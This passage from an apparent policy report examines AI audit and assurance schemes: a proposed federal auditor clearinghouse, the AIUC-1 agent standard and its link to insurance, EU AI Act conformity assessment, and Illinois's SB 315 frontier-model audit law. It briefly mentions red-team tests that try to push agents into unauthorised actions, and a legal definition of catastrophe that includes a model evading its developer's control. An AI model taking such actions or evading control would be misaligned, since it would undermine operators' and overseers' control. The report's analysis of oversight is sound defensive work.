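The Federation of American Scientists' September 2026 proposal combines several of these arrangements in a federal Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse. The clearinghouse would accredit auditors against minimum standards, and the government would oversee their work directly. Developers that opted in would pay fees to finance the auditors, including new firms. The clearinghouse would match auditors with audits, so developers would no longer choose their own auditors.

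The proposal leaves the audits to private firms partly because of two Supreme Court decisions, *Loper Bright* and *Slaughter*. In the Federation of American Scientists' view, these decisions have weakened the expertise and independence of federal agencies and exposed them to more partisan influence. That is a fair reason not to have an agency run every test, but a federal clearinghouse would face some of the same influence, because an administration could press it to accredit lenient auditors.

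With the clearinghouse, an auditor's next job would no longer depend on pleasing the last client, which was the worst feature of the old Gujarat system. Developers also couldn't try several auditors and keep the most favourable one. The clearinghouse's support for new firms could ease the shortage.

The clearinghouse's main flaw is that joining is optional. A developer with poor safeguards could stay out, or join and then leave after a bad report. If six companies paid equal fees, the clearinghouse would lose a sixth of its fee income when one left. That would give it a reason to keep developers happy, moving the conflict of interest from the auditor to the body that appoints the auditor. A compulsory fee, like the one listed companies pay towards accounting standards, would largely solve this.

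To match the Gujarat package, government oversight would also need surprise repeat checks. A second team could rerun a random fifth of an auditor's automated tests at a reasonable cost, though staff interviews would be harder to repeat. Copying the accuracy pay would be risky. In Gujarat, auditors and colleges measured the same pollutants with the same methods. AI auditors have no equally reliable reference, and if their pay depended on agreeing with a second team, they might leave out the unusual findings that matter most.

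### The case for letting clients pay

Clients pay for audits in many industries, and some economists and accountants would argue that liability, reputation and inspection can keep auditors honest. The old Gujarat system is a poor test of that view because the regulator barely reviewed the audits it received, so a false report carried little risk. Surprise checks and real penalties might have been enough even if the plants had kept paying the auditors. The trial can't rule this out because no group of plants got the checks without the other changes.

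Edelman's study offers the reply some support. BBBOnLine, a rival of TRUSTe, also charged websites for its privacy seal, up to $7,000 a year, but it examined applicants more thoroughly. Only three of its 287 certified sites in the study, about 1%, were untrustworthy. These numbers are too small to show that sites with the seal were better than others. Among sites with sign-up forms or downloads, BBBOnLine's did slightly worse than others, though that difference could also be due to chance. Its checks were also slow. When BBBOnLine closed the programme to new applicants, it had issued only 631 certificates and had a backlog.

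Edelman suggested that certifiers should be liable for negligence, and that regulators should ensure that complaints about certified sites are published. TRUSTe's terms forbade users to rely on its certificates. Rules like Edelman's would suit AI products such as the school tutor, where mistakes are frequent enough for parents to notice and a court could value the damage in money.

They are much less reliable for frontier models. A small audit firm could never pay for a catastrophe, so the threat of a lawsuit would stop growing once the damages exceeded the firm's assets. Reputation works only if people find out the auditor was wrong, and a missed danger might stay hidden for years. Arthur Andersen had a far bigger reputation to protect than any AI auditor has today, and it still approved Enron's accounts. Nobody yet inspects AI auditors as the PCAOB inspects accounting firms. Until somebody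 does, an outside body should choose the auditors of frontier developers.

For ordinary AI products, a government could find out whether client payment works by running a version of the Gujarat trial. If a state required audits of several hundred products, it could assign auditors to half of them at random, let the other companies choose their own, and have a second team repeat a sample of the tests in both groups. It should keep the repeat checks and penalties the same for both groups and change only who chooses and pays the auditor, so that it can isolate the effect of that change, which the Gujarat researchers could not do.

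## AIUC-1: a standard tied to insurance

An insurer that trusts a lenient audit may have to pay for failures the audit missed, so it has a reason to want an accurate one. The startup Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) has built its business on that idea. It publishes AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents, tests agents against it, issues certificates and sells insurance against the agents' failures. When AIUC launched publicly in July 2025 with $15 million from investors, it tied the price and availability of coverage to audit results, according to Insurance Journal's *AIUC Emerges From Stealth With $15M Seed* (2025).

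### What AIUC-1 requires

In July 2026, AIUC submitted *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* to the Financial Stability Board, which monitors risks to the world's financial system. The submission reproduces the standard's requirements. There are 51 in force, in six areas.

| Area | Requirements | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Data and privacy | 8 | Keep each customer's data separate; stop the agent leaking passwords |
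| Security | 10 | Detect attempts to manipulate the agent; control who can use it |
| Safety | 12 | Prevent harmful answers and answers on subjects outside the agent's job |
| Reliability | 4 | Prevent false statements and unauthorised actions |
| Accountability | 15 | Keep logs; name the person who approves each kind of change; plan for failures |
| Society | 2 | Guard against use in cyberattacks and in chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons |

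A consortium that includes more than 60 security leaders from large companies helped AIUC write the standard, according to Schellman, the first audit firm to work with it. Such companies buy AI agents, so they have a reason to resist requirements that are too easy to meet.

The two requirements on society are the loosest. A company may "implement or document" its guardrails against weapons and cyberattacks, so documentation alone could be enough. That is understandable for a small company that builds its agent on a frontier developer's model, since it can do little more than repeat what the developer says about its safeguards. But a certificate granted on that basis provides little evidence about the worst dangers.

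None of the 51 requirements sets a maximum failure rate. AIUC advised the Financial Stability Board to avoid universal numerical thresholds when judging how much an AI system matters to a bank. It also leaves each bank to decide whether an agent's remaining risk is acceptable. AIUC-1 is much more specific than the AI Risk Management Framework, but both leave the company to choose the maximum failure rate.

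### A refund that nobody authorised

AIUC illustrates the standard with an agent that tries to issue an unauthorised refund or uses the wrong payment tool. Under requirement D003, the company must restrict the agent's "tool calls", the commands it sends to other software. The company's evidence could include the settings that approve each tool, limits on the number or value of transactions, and a record of every call. Human approval for sensitive actions is optional.

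Under requirement D004, outside experts test these restrictions at least every three months. They try to make the agent take unauthorised actions, access restricted information or make decisions beyond its job. The report lists the pass criteria, the testers' findings, the company's fixes and the results of retesting.

If a shop says its agent cannot refund more than $500 without approval, testers can check that quite easily. They would find it harder to tell whether the agent gives too many $50 refunds to customers who invent convincing stories, because the shop has to define "too many" first.

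### Who tests, who audits and who has passed

An outside firm audits the company's controls once a year, and AIUC runs the technical tests each quarter. AIUC then reviews the results and issues the certificate. Besides Schellman, the auditors include BSI, the British standards and certification company. BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* describes the company's role as auditing governance, policies and operational controls. Sensiba, another audit firm, has provisional accreditation.

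AIUC accredits these firms itself. In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, Zeltser contrasts this with ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard on managing AI, for which independent bodies accredit the certifiers. He also points out that the company seeking a certificate chooses its auditor, as Gujarat's factories did, and that AIUC-1 does not define "AI agent". A company can therefore decide which agent, tools and data the audit covers. AIUC could easily close part of that gap by adding to the standard the definition it proposed to the Financial Stability Board.

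Quarterly tests are frequent by auditing standards, but a company could replace the model inside its agent the day after one. AIUC's submission recommends a targeted reassessment after any change to the agent's model, instructions, tools or permissions. AIUC-1 itself requires the company to run its own tests before making changes that need formal approval. Customers therefore mostly depend on the company's own checks until the next quarterly test. Zeltser advises buyers to ask for the latest quarterly results, because the certificate reflects only the annual audit.

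Fieldguide, which makes AI agents for audit and advisory firms, announced its AIUC-1 certification in May after an audit by Schellman (Fieldguide, 2026). BlackLine, whose software handles companies' financial operations, followed in November (Bramwell, 2026). Fieldguide said the certification "validates" that its agents operate safely, but AIUC told the Financial Stability Board that certification should not imply a guarantee of safety.

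### The accountants join in

In October 2026 AIUC began a joint offering with the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA). It combines AIUC-1 with SOC 2, an examination in which an accountant reports on a service company's controls over matters such as security, confidentiality and privacy. The partners describe the result as the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents (Bramwell 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). Desai, who runs Schellman, calls the offering promising.

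The combination makes sense because the two checks cover different faults. A SOC 2 examination might reveal that former employees can still log in to a payment system, while AIUC's tests might show that a customer can talk the agent into making a payment. The AICPA also brings an established profession with its own rules on competence and independence. Those rules have not removed commercial pressure, though. Zeltser says that firms competing for repeat business have threatened SOC 2's credibility by promising "fast and easy" reports. The AICPA is now revising the SOC 2 criteria and will take comments until 15 January 2027 (O'Bannon, 2026, *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria*).

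### How an insurer could enforce a limit

Suppose a shop's agent handles a million conversations a year and wrongly pays out $200 in one of every 10,000. The expected yearly loss is

1,000,000 × 1/10,000 × $200 = $20,000

If a better safeguard cuts the error rate to one in 100,000, the expected loss falls to $2,000. An insurer could then reduce the premium by up to $18,000, and a safeguard that costs $10,000 a year would pay for itself. *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, whose lead author works with AIUC, recommends using test scores to set premiums this way.

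A careless company can pay a higher premium and keep operating. Exclusions and conditions are stricter. The insurer could exclude refunds above $1,000 that no employee approved, or cover the shop only if it keeps its records and passes each quarterly test. It could also refuse to insure any agent whose error rate exceeds a set limit. If the shop's customers or lenders insist on insurance, that refusal has much the same effect as withdrawing a licence.

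AIUC's founders expect this to happen. *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure* (Trout, Dattani and Kvist), which they wrote with a consultant to the company, cites Microsoft's promise in late 2023 to protect customers from copyright claims over its AI tools. Within months OpenAI, Adobe and others had made similar promises, and smaller companies bought insurance so that they could too. This is a good example of buyers' demands spreading through a market. But copyright owners can identify their losses and afford lawyers, and not everyone an AI agent might harm can do the same.

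The same article credits car insurers, who founded a road safety institute in 1959, with contributing to a 90% fall in American road deaths per mile over the 20th century. Most of that fall came before 1959, so the figure is weak evidence of what insurers achieved, although the institute's crash tests have put pressure on carmakers.

An insurer also has no financial reason to prevent harm it won't have to pay for. If a chatbot makes a user emotionally dependent and the user has no legal claim, the premium will not reflect the damage. A policy's limit has a similar effect, because an insurer providing $5 million of cover pays the same for an accident that does $5 million of damage as for one that does $5 billion. An insurer could accept a fairly high rate of dangerous recommendations from an AI system used on the power grid if the premiums covered the claims, but line workers might not.

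### Exclusions and explicit cover

For years, most insurance policies did not mention AI. Insurers have been deciding whether to exclude it or cover it explicitly. American International Group, W. R. Berkley and Great American asked regulators for permission to limit their liability for claims involving chatbots and other AI systems, according to a Financial Times report cited by S&P Global. Claims can be very large. In September 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to authors who accused it of pirating their books.

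Other insurers have begun to sell explicit AI cover. In February 2026 AIUC, with backing from traditional insurers, issued the voice-AI company ElevenLabs what AIUC calls the world's first insurance policy for an AI agent. The policy covers data leaks and financial losses from false statements, according to TBPN Digest's *AIUC launches the world's first AI insurance policy with ElevenLabs* (2026). In September the insurer CFC added explicit AI cover to its intellectual property policy, according to Recamara's *CFC adds affirmative AI cover to its IP policy* (2026).

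Businesses clearly want such cover. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* cites surveys in which more than 90% of business leaders wanted insurance designed for frontier AI, and about 60% had slowed their use of AI because they feared errors. But insurers may not yet be good judges of the risk. Nearly half of surveyed underwriters at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, thought their customers managed AI risk adequately, while only one business in five reported a mature system for governing autonomous agents. The underwriters and businesses answered different questions in separate surveys, so the gap is only suggestive.

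An exclusion does not necessarily make anyone safer. A company that loses its coverage may improve its agent to regain coverage, or it may carry on uninsured and leave its victims with a claim against a business that can't pay.

### Too few claims to learn from

To price cover from experience, an insurer needs to know what each failure cost, what caused it, which version of the agent was running and which safeguards were on. It also needs to know how much customers used the agents, because ten failures in a thousand conversations are much worse than ten in a million. AIUC's submission proposes recording near misses too, and the control that prevented each loss.

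*Underwriting the Agent Economy* calls for a shared industry database, mandatory disclosure of severe incidents and a voluntary, anonymous reporting scheme at NIST like the one NASA runs for aviation. It cites the Closed Claims Project, which pooled medical malpractice claims and used them to develop safer practices. The precedent is encouraging, but that project had many claims to study.

AI insurers will have to wait for evidence that certification reduces claims. Certification might, for example, halve an agent's yearly chance of a claim, from 2% to 1%. By a standard statistical calculation, an insurer would need to observe about 2,300 certified agents and 2,300 uncertified ones for a year to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the 5% significance level. Even then, the difference might exist because certified companies were more careful to begin with. The agents would also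 have changed during the year. The paper reports that the length of the tasks they can complete alone doubles roughly every four months, which is about an eightfold increase in a year.

The paper therefore treats test results as a substitute for claims history. This is a reasonable start, since a red team can find a weakness before any customer loses money. But an insurer cannot know how much a good score should reduce the premium until it has compared scores with claims. The first policy dates from February 2026, so there has been little time to make that comparison.

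### When a thousand customers claim at once

Insurance works best when losses are independent. An insurer with 1,000 policies on AI agents, each with a 1% chance of a $1 million claim in any year, expects to pay $10 million a year. If the agents fail independently, it will very rarely pay more than $20 million. But if every agent uses the same model and can fail only through a shared defect, which has a 1% chance of appearing each year, the risk is different. The average is still $10 million, but the insurer pays nothing in most years and $1 billion in a year when the defect appears.

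Real portfolios fall between these extremes. Three companies supply most of the models, so an insurer can spread its risk across only a few suppliers. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* advises insurers to exclude losses that they cannot yet insure, such as those from a failure at the model's supplier. That would protect the insurer from bankruptcy, but the shop would have no cover if a faulty update reached every agent built on the model, and the premium would give the model's developer no reason to prevent such an update.

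Losses from some disasters would exceed any insurer's capital. The paper warns that an AI catastrophe with about $100 billion in direct damage could cost several trillion dollars in lost output if it set off an economic slowdown and insurers suddenly withdrew cover. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the collapse of terrorism insurance delayed construction and grounded aircraft. For the largest AI risks, the paper suggests a mutual insurer owned by frontier developers, catastrophe bonds, special liability rules and government support.

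### The nuclear precedent

Nuclear power is the paper's example of an industry that insurance helped to create. In the 1950s, private insurers would not offer enough cover for a serious reactor accident, and companies hesitated to build reactors without it. The Price–Anderson Act of 1957 required operators of large reactors to buy the most cover that private insurers could supply, which was then $60 million. The government promised up to $500 million more, and the Act capped liability at the sum of the two.

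The present system has two layers. A pool of private insurers covers about the first $500 million of claims from an accident. If claims exceed that, every operator in the country must contribute up to about $160 million for each of its reactors, which brings the total to roughly $16 billion. The operators owe nothing beyond that, and Congress would have to decide whether to compensate the remaining victims.

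The shared layer could be worth copying for AI, because it gives each company a financial reason to care about its rivals' safety. But the United States has only about half a dozen frontier developers to share the cost, compared with more than 90 reactors. Six developers would each have to contribute about $2.7 billion to raise $16 billion, which would still cover less than a sixth of the paper's $100 billion catastrophe.

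A liability cap would be harder to justify. It encourages investment by making a company's maximum liability predictable, but the public bears any damage above the cap. Nuclear operators accept a cap together with federal licences, inspections and limits on reactor risk. Frontier developers have no equivalent licence, so a cap would remove one of their few financial reasons to prevent the worst disasters.

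### One company in four roles

AIUC writes the standard, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance. Zeltser reports that the security specialist Zack Korman argues this creates a conflict of interest at every step, and compares AIUC to the credit rating agencies. Every certificate AIUC issues can help it sell a policy, so it has a reason to keep its tests easy enough to pass.

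The founders reply that their insurance business gives them the opposite incentive, because losses on certified agents would hit AIUC directly. Rating agencies could not have given as good an answer, since they did not insure the securities they rated. The strength of this incentive depends on AIUC's contracts with the insurers behind its policies. AIUC has a strong reason to test carefully if it loses a good part of its income when claims are high, but less reason if it mostly earns commission on sales and the insurers pay the claims. Even with the stronger incentive, a failure by a certified agent that has no policy would damage AIUC's reputation without costing it a claim.

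AIUC acknowledged its commercial interest to the Financial Stability Board and asked it not to favour any one certification scheme. AIUC also warned that relying on a few assurance providers or testing methods could create "correlated false confidence". The warning applies to AIUC's own scheme, because AIUC runs the technical tests for every certificate. A problem the tests miss could affect all certified agents and the price of every policy based on the results.

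AIUC could reduce the conflict without giving up insurance. An outside body could accredit its auditors, and a laboratory with no share in the premiums could repeat a random sample of its tests. AIUC could also publish the claims record of certified agents and disclose how much of its income depends on those claims. Buyers could then judge the founders' reply.

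## Europe's AI Act: harmonised standards and notified bodies

AIUC both writes a standard and issues certificates against it. The European Union divides that work among lawmakers, standards organisations and outside assessors. Its AI Act of 2024 makes compliance compulsory for "high-risk" AI, which could seriously harm people's health, safety or rights. The Act states its requirements in general terms. The maker of a high-risk system must manage its risks, train it on suitable data, keep records, let people oversee it, and make it accurate, robust and secure.

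Engineers need more detail than the AI Act gives, so the European Commission, the EU's executive, asked two private organisations, CEN and CENELEC, to write technical standards. Standards that European bodies write at the Commission's request are called harmonised standards. The Commission checks each finished text against the law and, if satisfied, cites it in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette. A maker that follows a cited standard gets a "presumption of conformity", which means authorities treat its product as meeting the legal requirements the standard covers unless they can show otherwise. Makers may ignore the standard but must then prove compliance another way. The EU has divided work between legislators and standards bodies like this since 1985.

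A conformity assessment is the check that a product meets the law. Some makers may do it themselves, while others need a notified body, an outside organisation that a national government has designated as competent and reported to the Commission. Most notified bodies are private companies. A product that passes carries the CE mark, which is often based only on the maker's own assessment.

### Software that looks for strokes

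Suppose a company sells software that reads brain scans and alerts doctors to possible strokes. Because a missed stroke can kill, medical device law requires a notified body to approve the software, and that requirement makes it high-risk under the AI Act. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, confirms that the company follows the medical device procedure and that the same assessment also covers the AI requirements.

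The company chooses and pays its notified body. Medical device law bars companies from applying to two at once, and notified bodies tell one another about withdrawn applications, which makes shopping for a lenient one harder. The company submits a file on the software's intended use, hazards, training data and test results. The notified body reviews the file and audits the company's quality management system, meaning its procedures for designing, testing and monitoring its products.

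The AI Act gives the notified body access to the training and test data when it needs them. If the company's tests are unsatisfactory, the notified body has to run its own. It can also examine the trained model, including its parameters, but only after other reasonable methods have failed. As written, the Act provides deeper access than most outside evaluators of frontier models have had.

After approval, the company must monitor the software in use and report serious incidents. A substantial change requires a new assessment, but if the software keeps learning, changes that the company planned and described in its original file do not count as substantial. This lets hospitals get routine improvements without waiting months, but the notified body has to approve those changes before anyone has seen their effects. A company that breaks the rules risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its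 worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, and national authorities can order a recall.

### Systems that makers assess themselves

Many high-risk systems never go to a notified body.

| AI system | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
| Software that detects strokes on brain scans | A notified body |
| Software that identifies people from camera footage | The maker, if it has fully applied harmonised standards or the Commission's own specifications; otherwise a notified body |
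| A toy with AI that performs a safety function | The maker, if it has applied standards covering all the toy and AI requirements; otherwise a notified body |
| Software that ranks job applicants, marks exams or scores borrowers | The maker |
| Safety software for electricity, gas or water supplies | The maker |

The power grid system that recommends switching steps would probably belong in the last row. Its European supplier could declare that it meets the Act, with no outside check required before the system is used. According to the Act's preamble, lawmakers limited compulsory outside assessment "at least in an initial phase" because outside certifiers had little experience with such systems. That is a fair reason to let the maker of an exam-marking program assess its own product for now, but it is less convincing for a system that could energise a line while a crew is repairing it, because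 electrical safety already has experienced inspectors who could learn about AI.

The 2026 amendments create one exception to the rule that developers choose their assessors. When a developer builds a high-risk system on its own general-purpose model and needs outside approval, the Commission's AI Office is responsible for the assessment and delegates it to a notified body. The exception excludes AI in medical devices and other regulated products, so it will mainly affect biometric systems. The developer still pays the notified body directly.

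### One standard and two postponed deadlines

The Commission requested the AI standards in May 2023 and wanted them by April 2025. CEN and CENELEC missed that deadline and then an extended one in August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated on 21 October 2026. As of that update, they had published one harmonised standard, on quality management systems, and were still developing the rest. A published standard gives makers a presumption of conformity only once the Commission cites it.

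The European Commission told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that it had examined an existing international standard, ISO/IEC 42001, and found it unsuitable for the Act's rules on quality management. The main problem was that international management standards usually use "risk" to mean uncertainty about whether an organisation will achieve its objectives, while the Act uses it to mean harm to people. A company could therefore manage the risks to its objectives very well and still sell a dangerous product.

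The delay was one reason lawmakers postponed the rules. Those for uses such as hiring, biometric identification and power supply now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. Those for AI in medical devices and other regulated products apply from 2 August 2028 instead of 2 August 2027. This system no longer covers machinery, and the Commission must add equivalent AI requirements to the separate law on machines by 2 August 2028.

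Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that the Commission had wanted the compliance period to begin only after it confirmed that standards and other aids were available. The governments and the Parliament preferred fixed dates, which are easier for companies to plan for but could still arrive before the standards are ready.

A company that has sold even one unit of a system before the relevant date can keep selling the same model without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. The stroke software would still have to satisfy medical device law. But the rule gives companies a reason to launch just before the deadline and then leave the design alone, when a good safety rule would encourage them to improve it.

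Few notified bodies, if any, had been designated under the AI Act by late 2026. DEKRA, a German testing company, announced that it was the first body accredited for biometric AI, having received its accreditation from the Dutch Accreditation Council. Accreditation is evidence of competence, but a government still has to designate the company. Team-NB, the association of notified bodies for medical devices, said in May that procedures to designate its members for AI might not begin until early 2027. That would leave less than two years to designate them and assess every product.

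Existing notified bodies for medical devices can temporarily assess AI if a national authority has already checked their independence and relevant expertise. They must apply for an AI designation by 28 January 2028. According to the amending law's preamble, this temporary power lasts 18 months from July 2026, ending about six months before the AI requirements for medical devices take effect. A body still waiting for its designation when the power ends could leave its customers without an assessor.

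None of this certifies frontier models themselves. The Commission hasn't requested standards for general-purpose models and refers developers to a code of practice, which can help them comply but gives no presumption of conformity.

### How many missed strokes are acceptable

The Act sets no maximum error rate. Article 9 requires the maker to reduce risks until those that remain are "judged to be acceptable", and to test the system against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that the maker has defined beforehand. The maker of the stroke software therefore proposes its own limit on missed strokes.

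The standards could in theory set a numerical limit, such as a maximum error rate. Outsiders can't fully check whether they will, because standards under development are confidential, according to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), and the public can comment on a draft only at a set stage. But a common limit is unlikely, because the standards have to cover uses as different as stroke software and exam marking. The one standard that CEN and CENELEC have published covers a company's procedures, for which an error rate would not be appropriate.

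The Commission wants the standards to be precise. In February 2025, about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts against a checklist. Under its criteria, a standard should leave no room for arbitrary choices and its tests should be reproducible. The officials found problems with the level of detail in the technical requirements. Better test methods would let a hospital compare two products fairly, even without a common limit.

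The maker of medical software must convince a notified body that the benefits to patients outweigh the risks, and the body can compare the software's misses with those of doctors and rival products. The supplier of the grid system needs no such approval before sale. It is in much the same position as an American utility using the AI RMF, except that a European authority could later challenge its choice and impose a fine.

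### The implants that passed inspection

The protection a notified body provides depends on what it checks. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) filled many of its breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical gel in its approved design. About 300,000 women worldwide received PIP implants, which ruptured more often than other makes. The notified body, Germany's TÜV Rheinland, had approved PIP's quality system and inspected it for years. The fraud came to light in March 2010, when the French medical regulator inspected the factory after surgeons reported an unusual number of ruptures.

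The EU's Court of Justice set out the history in 2017, in a case brought by a German patient, Elisabeth Schmitt. TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008, all of them announced in advance. It never examined the company's business records or had an implant tested. Schmitt argued that delivery notes and invoices would have shown that PIP was not using the approved gel. PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, admitted that he had ordered staff to hide the truth from the inspectors, and announced visits make such concealment easier.

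The court ruled that the law at the time did not generally require a notified body to make surprise visits, test devices or read business records. The body had to act only when it had evidence that a device might not comply. This left a large gap, because a body that made no such checks was unlikely to find that evidence. French courts disagreed for years about TÜV Rheinland's liability, and a Paris appeal court found it negligent in 2021. The company maintained that PIP had deceived it too.

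The EU tightened the rules in 2013 and again in a medical device law that took full effect in 2021. Notified bodies must now make an unannounced visit at least once every five years and test samples of the product. Experts from the Commission and other countries help to examine a notified body before its government designates it, so a lenient national authority can't easily approve a poor one. These are improvements, although five years is a long time between unannounced visits. The stricter rules also made notified bodies scarcer. In 2023 the EU had to give makers of older devices until 2027 or 2028 to obtain new certificates, partly because notified bodies could not handle the work.

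An AI company could deceive a notified body as the breast implant maker PIP did, by showing it one model and selling hospitals another. Surgeons could see PIP's ruptured implants, but a gradual rise in missed strokes might go unnoticed for a long time. The stroke software is subject to unannounced audits because it is a medical device. The AI Act's own procedure, which biometric systems follow, requires only periodic audits, during which the notified body "may" run further tests, and it sets no minimum number of unannounced checks. Lawmakers should have copied the medical device rule on unannounced audits too, especially as an inspector can compare a model's digital fingerprint with the approved version's in minutes.

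### Private committees and public rights

Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate influence in the EU, complained to the Ombudsman about how CEN and CENELEC write the AI standards. It argued that large technology companies dominate the work and that the public cannot see the minutes or learn which companies the experts work for. The Court of Justice ruled in 2016 that harmonised standards form part of EU law. A committee that decides how to test a hiring tool for bias, or how closely a person must supervise it, therefore helps determine what a legal right means in practice.

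The Commission replies that companies have much of the technical knowledge needed to turn law into specifications and are the standards' main users. In a 2025 survey, civil society groups, public authorities, academics and independents together made up more than half of the AI committee's experts. The EU also funds groups that represent consumers, workers, small businesses and the environment. One of them, the consumer group ANEC, gets about €1.37 million a year for its work on standards of all kinds. Seven Commission officials follow the AI committee as non-voting observers.

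Once the experts have finished a standard, the Commission can refuse to cite it, and the Parliament or a national government can formally object to it. The Commission can also write its own "common specifications" if the standards are inadequate. These controls are stronger than any that public authorities have over UL 3115 or AIUC-1. They work best against a standard that plainly contradicts the Act. The Commission says it may not interfere with technical content that satisfies the law, which could include a weak test for bias.

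The Commission's case on secrecy is weaker. It pointed out in its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) that the organisations' code of conduct includes transparency. But the same code says that participants who use information from outside the official minutes should not reveal one another's identity or affiliation without consent. The Commission has no official figures on whom the experts represent, so the survey is hard to check. Even a head count would not show who wrote the important passages.

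The Commission also argues that drafts have no legal effect until it cites them, and that releasing the working papers would harm CEN and CENELEC's commercial interests. The first point is legally correct, but the experts have made most of the choices by the time the Commission cites a standard. CEN and CENELEC sell standards, so they have some reason to protect drafts. That hardly justifies hiding an expert's employer, which has no commercial value as information. On 27 November 2026 the Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission for more transparency (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). The Commission could start by requiring a public list of experts and their employers in its next request for standards.

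## Illinois's audit law and proposals to license private verifiers

Illinois's SB 315 will require the largest AI developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. Like Europe's AI Act, it does not require frontier models to pass an outside check before release. The state Senate passed the bill by 52 votes to 5 and the House by 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026, as Levi, Ridgway and colleagues report in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).

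### What the Illinois auditor examines

Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* covers companies that train a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. Only "large" developers, those that together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year, need an audit. A well-funded startup with a powerful model but little revenue does not need one, though it still has to publish basic facts about each new model and report serious incidents.

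A large developer must publish a framework that explains how it manages catastrophic risk. The Act defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of property damage. The incident must also involve a model that evades the control of its developer or user, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight, or expert-level help from the model with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.

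The auditor checks whether the developer has written such a framework and followed it. The audit also covers the safety report for each new model, the summaries of internal risks that the developer sends to the state (normally every three months) and the truth of its public statements about catastrophic risk. The duty to report serious incidents within 72 hours is in a different part of the Act, so the audit does not have to cover it. This omission is odd because an outside auditor with access to internal records would be well placed to notice an incident the company had not reported.

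The duties to have a framework and to hire an auditor both begin on 1 January 2028. The first auditors could therefore have only a few weeks of compliance to examine, although California already requires large developers to publish similar frameworks.

### The developer's own threshold

The Act does not set a maximum level of risk for a model. Its figures of 50 people and $1 billion define how bad an event must be to count as catastrophic, but it does not limit how likely such an event may be. The framework must describe the developer's own thresholds for deciding whether a model has dangerous capabilities, and how the developer responds when a model reaches one.

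Suppose a developer promises in its framework to add extra safeguards to any model that can break into a well-defended network unaided. The auditor can check whether the company tested for this ability, whether the model reached the threshold and whether the safeguards were in place at release. A rival that promises only to "consider" safeguards in the same situation could release an equally dangerous model without them and get a clean audit.

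The Act does make such promises enforceable, since a developer that breaks its own framework can be fined. But the risk of a fine also gives companies a reason to promise less. A developer may change its framework at any time if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. It could therefore loosen a threshold, release a model the same day and disclose the change weeks later. Lawmakers could have prevented this by requiring developers to publish a change before relying on it.

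The rule on public statements is stricter in one respect, because compliance depends on whether a company's statements match the facts. A developer breaks the law if it calls a model safe when its own tests show a catastrophic risk, unless it made the statement in good faith and on reasonable grounds.

### The auditor and the published report

An auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting with people who understand frontier model safety. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, as Gujarat's factories chose and paid theirs before the reforms, but the payment can't depend on the audit's result.

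Nobody licenses the auditors or inspects their work. The Act requires them to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but Brundage and colleagues found in January that no detailed, widely accepted criteria existed for a frontier audit. Two honest auditors could therefore both comply while doing very different amounts of work.

The developer must provide all the materials the auditor reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of anything it has published with redactions. It may require the auditor to read them on its premises and may restrict copying and note-taking. The Act does not mention staff interviews or model tests, so an auditor who wants them will have to argue that the audit requires them.

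The report must state whether the developer has substantially complied, describe any material departures and assess its internal controls in detail. It must also disclose the methods, the people involved and any conflicts of interest, and the lead auditor must sign it. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy, which it also sends to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency.

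The developer decides what to redact to protect trade secrets, security or public safety. It must describe the kind of material it removed and explain why, where it can do so safely. Even state officials who ask for the report are entitled only to a redacted version, so the attorney general may have to decide whether to sue without seeing the most important pages. Illinois should at least have required the auditor to confirm that the public summary is fair, as Brundage and colleagues propose, since that would cost almost nothing.

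A first violation carries a civil penalty of up to $1 million, and each later one up to $3 million. The penalties cover missing audits, missing reports, false statements and violations of the developer's framework. Only the attorney general can sue, and the Act gives injured people no new right to do so. For a company that only just qualifies as large, $1 million is 0.2% of a year's revenue. It is also about what Brundage and colleagues estimate a moderately thorough audit costs, so a developer would save little or nothing by paying for the audit instead of the first fine. An unfavorable audit report carries no penalty of its own and doesn't stop the developer from selling the model.

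### California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

Illinois took its definitions and general structure from California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). All three laws require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. California's law took effect in January 2026 and gives developers 15 days to report an incident, while New York's takes effect in January 2027 and gives them 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Latham & Watkins notes in *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) that Illinois's compulsory audit has "no analog" in either state. In California and New York, officials and the public mostly have to rely on what developers publish about themselves and what employees or journalists reveal.

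### Regulatory markets

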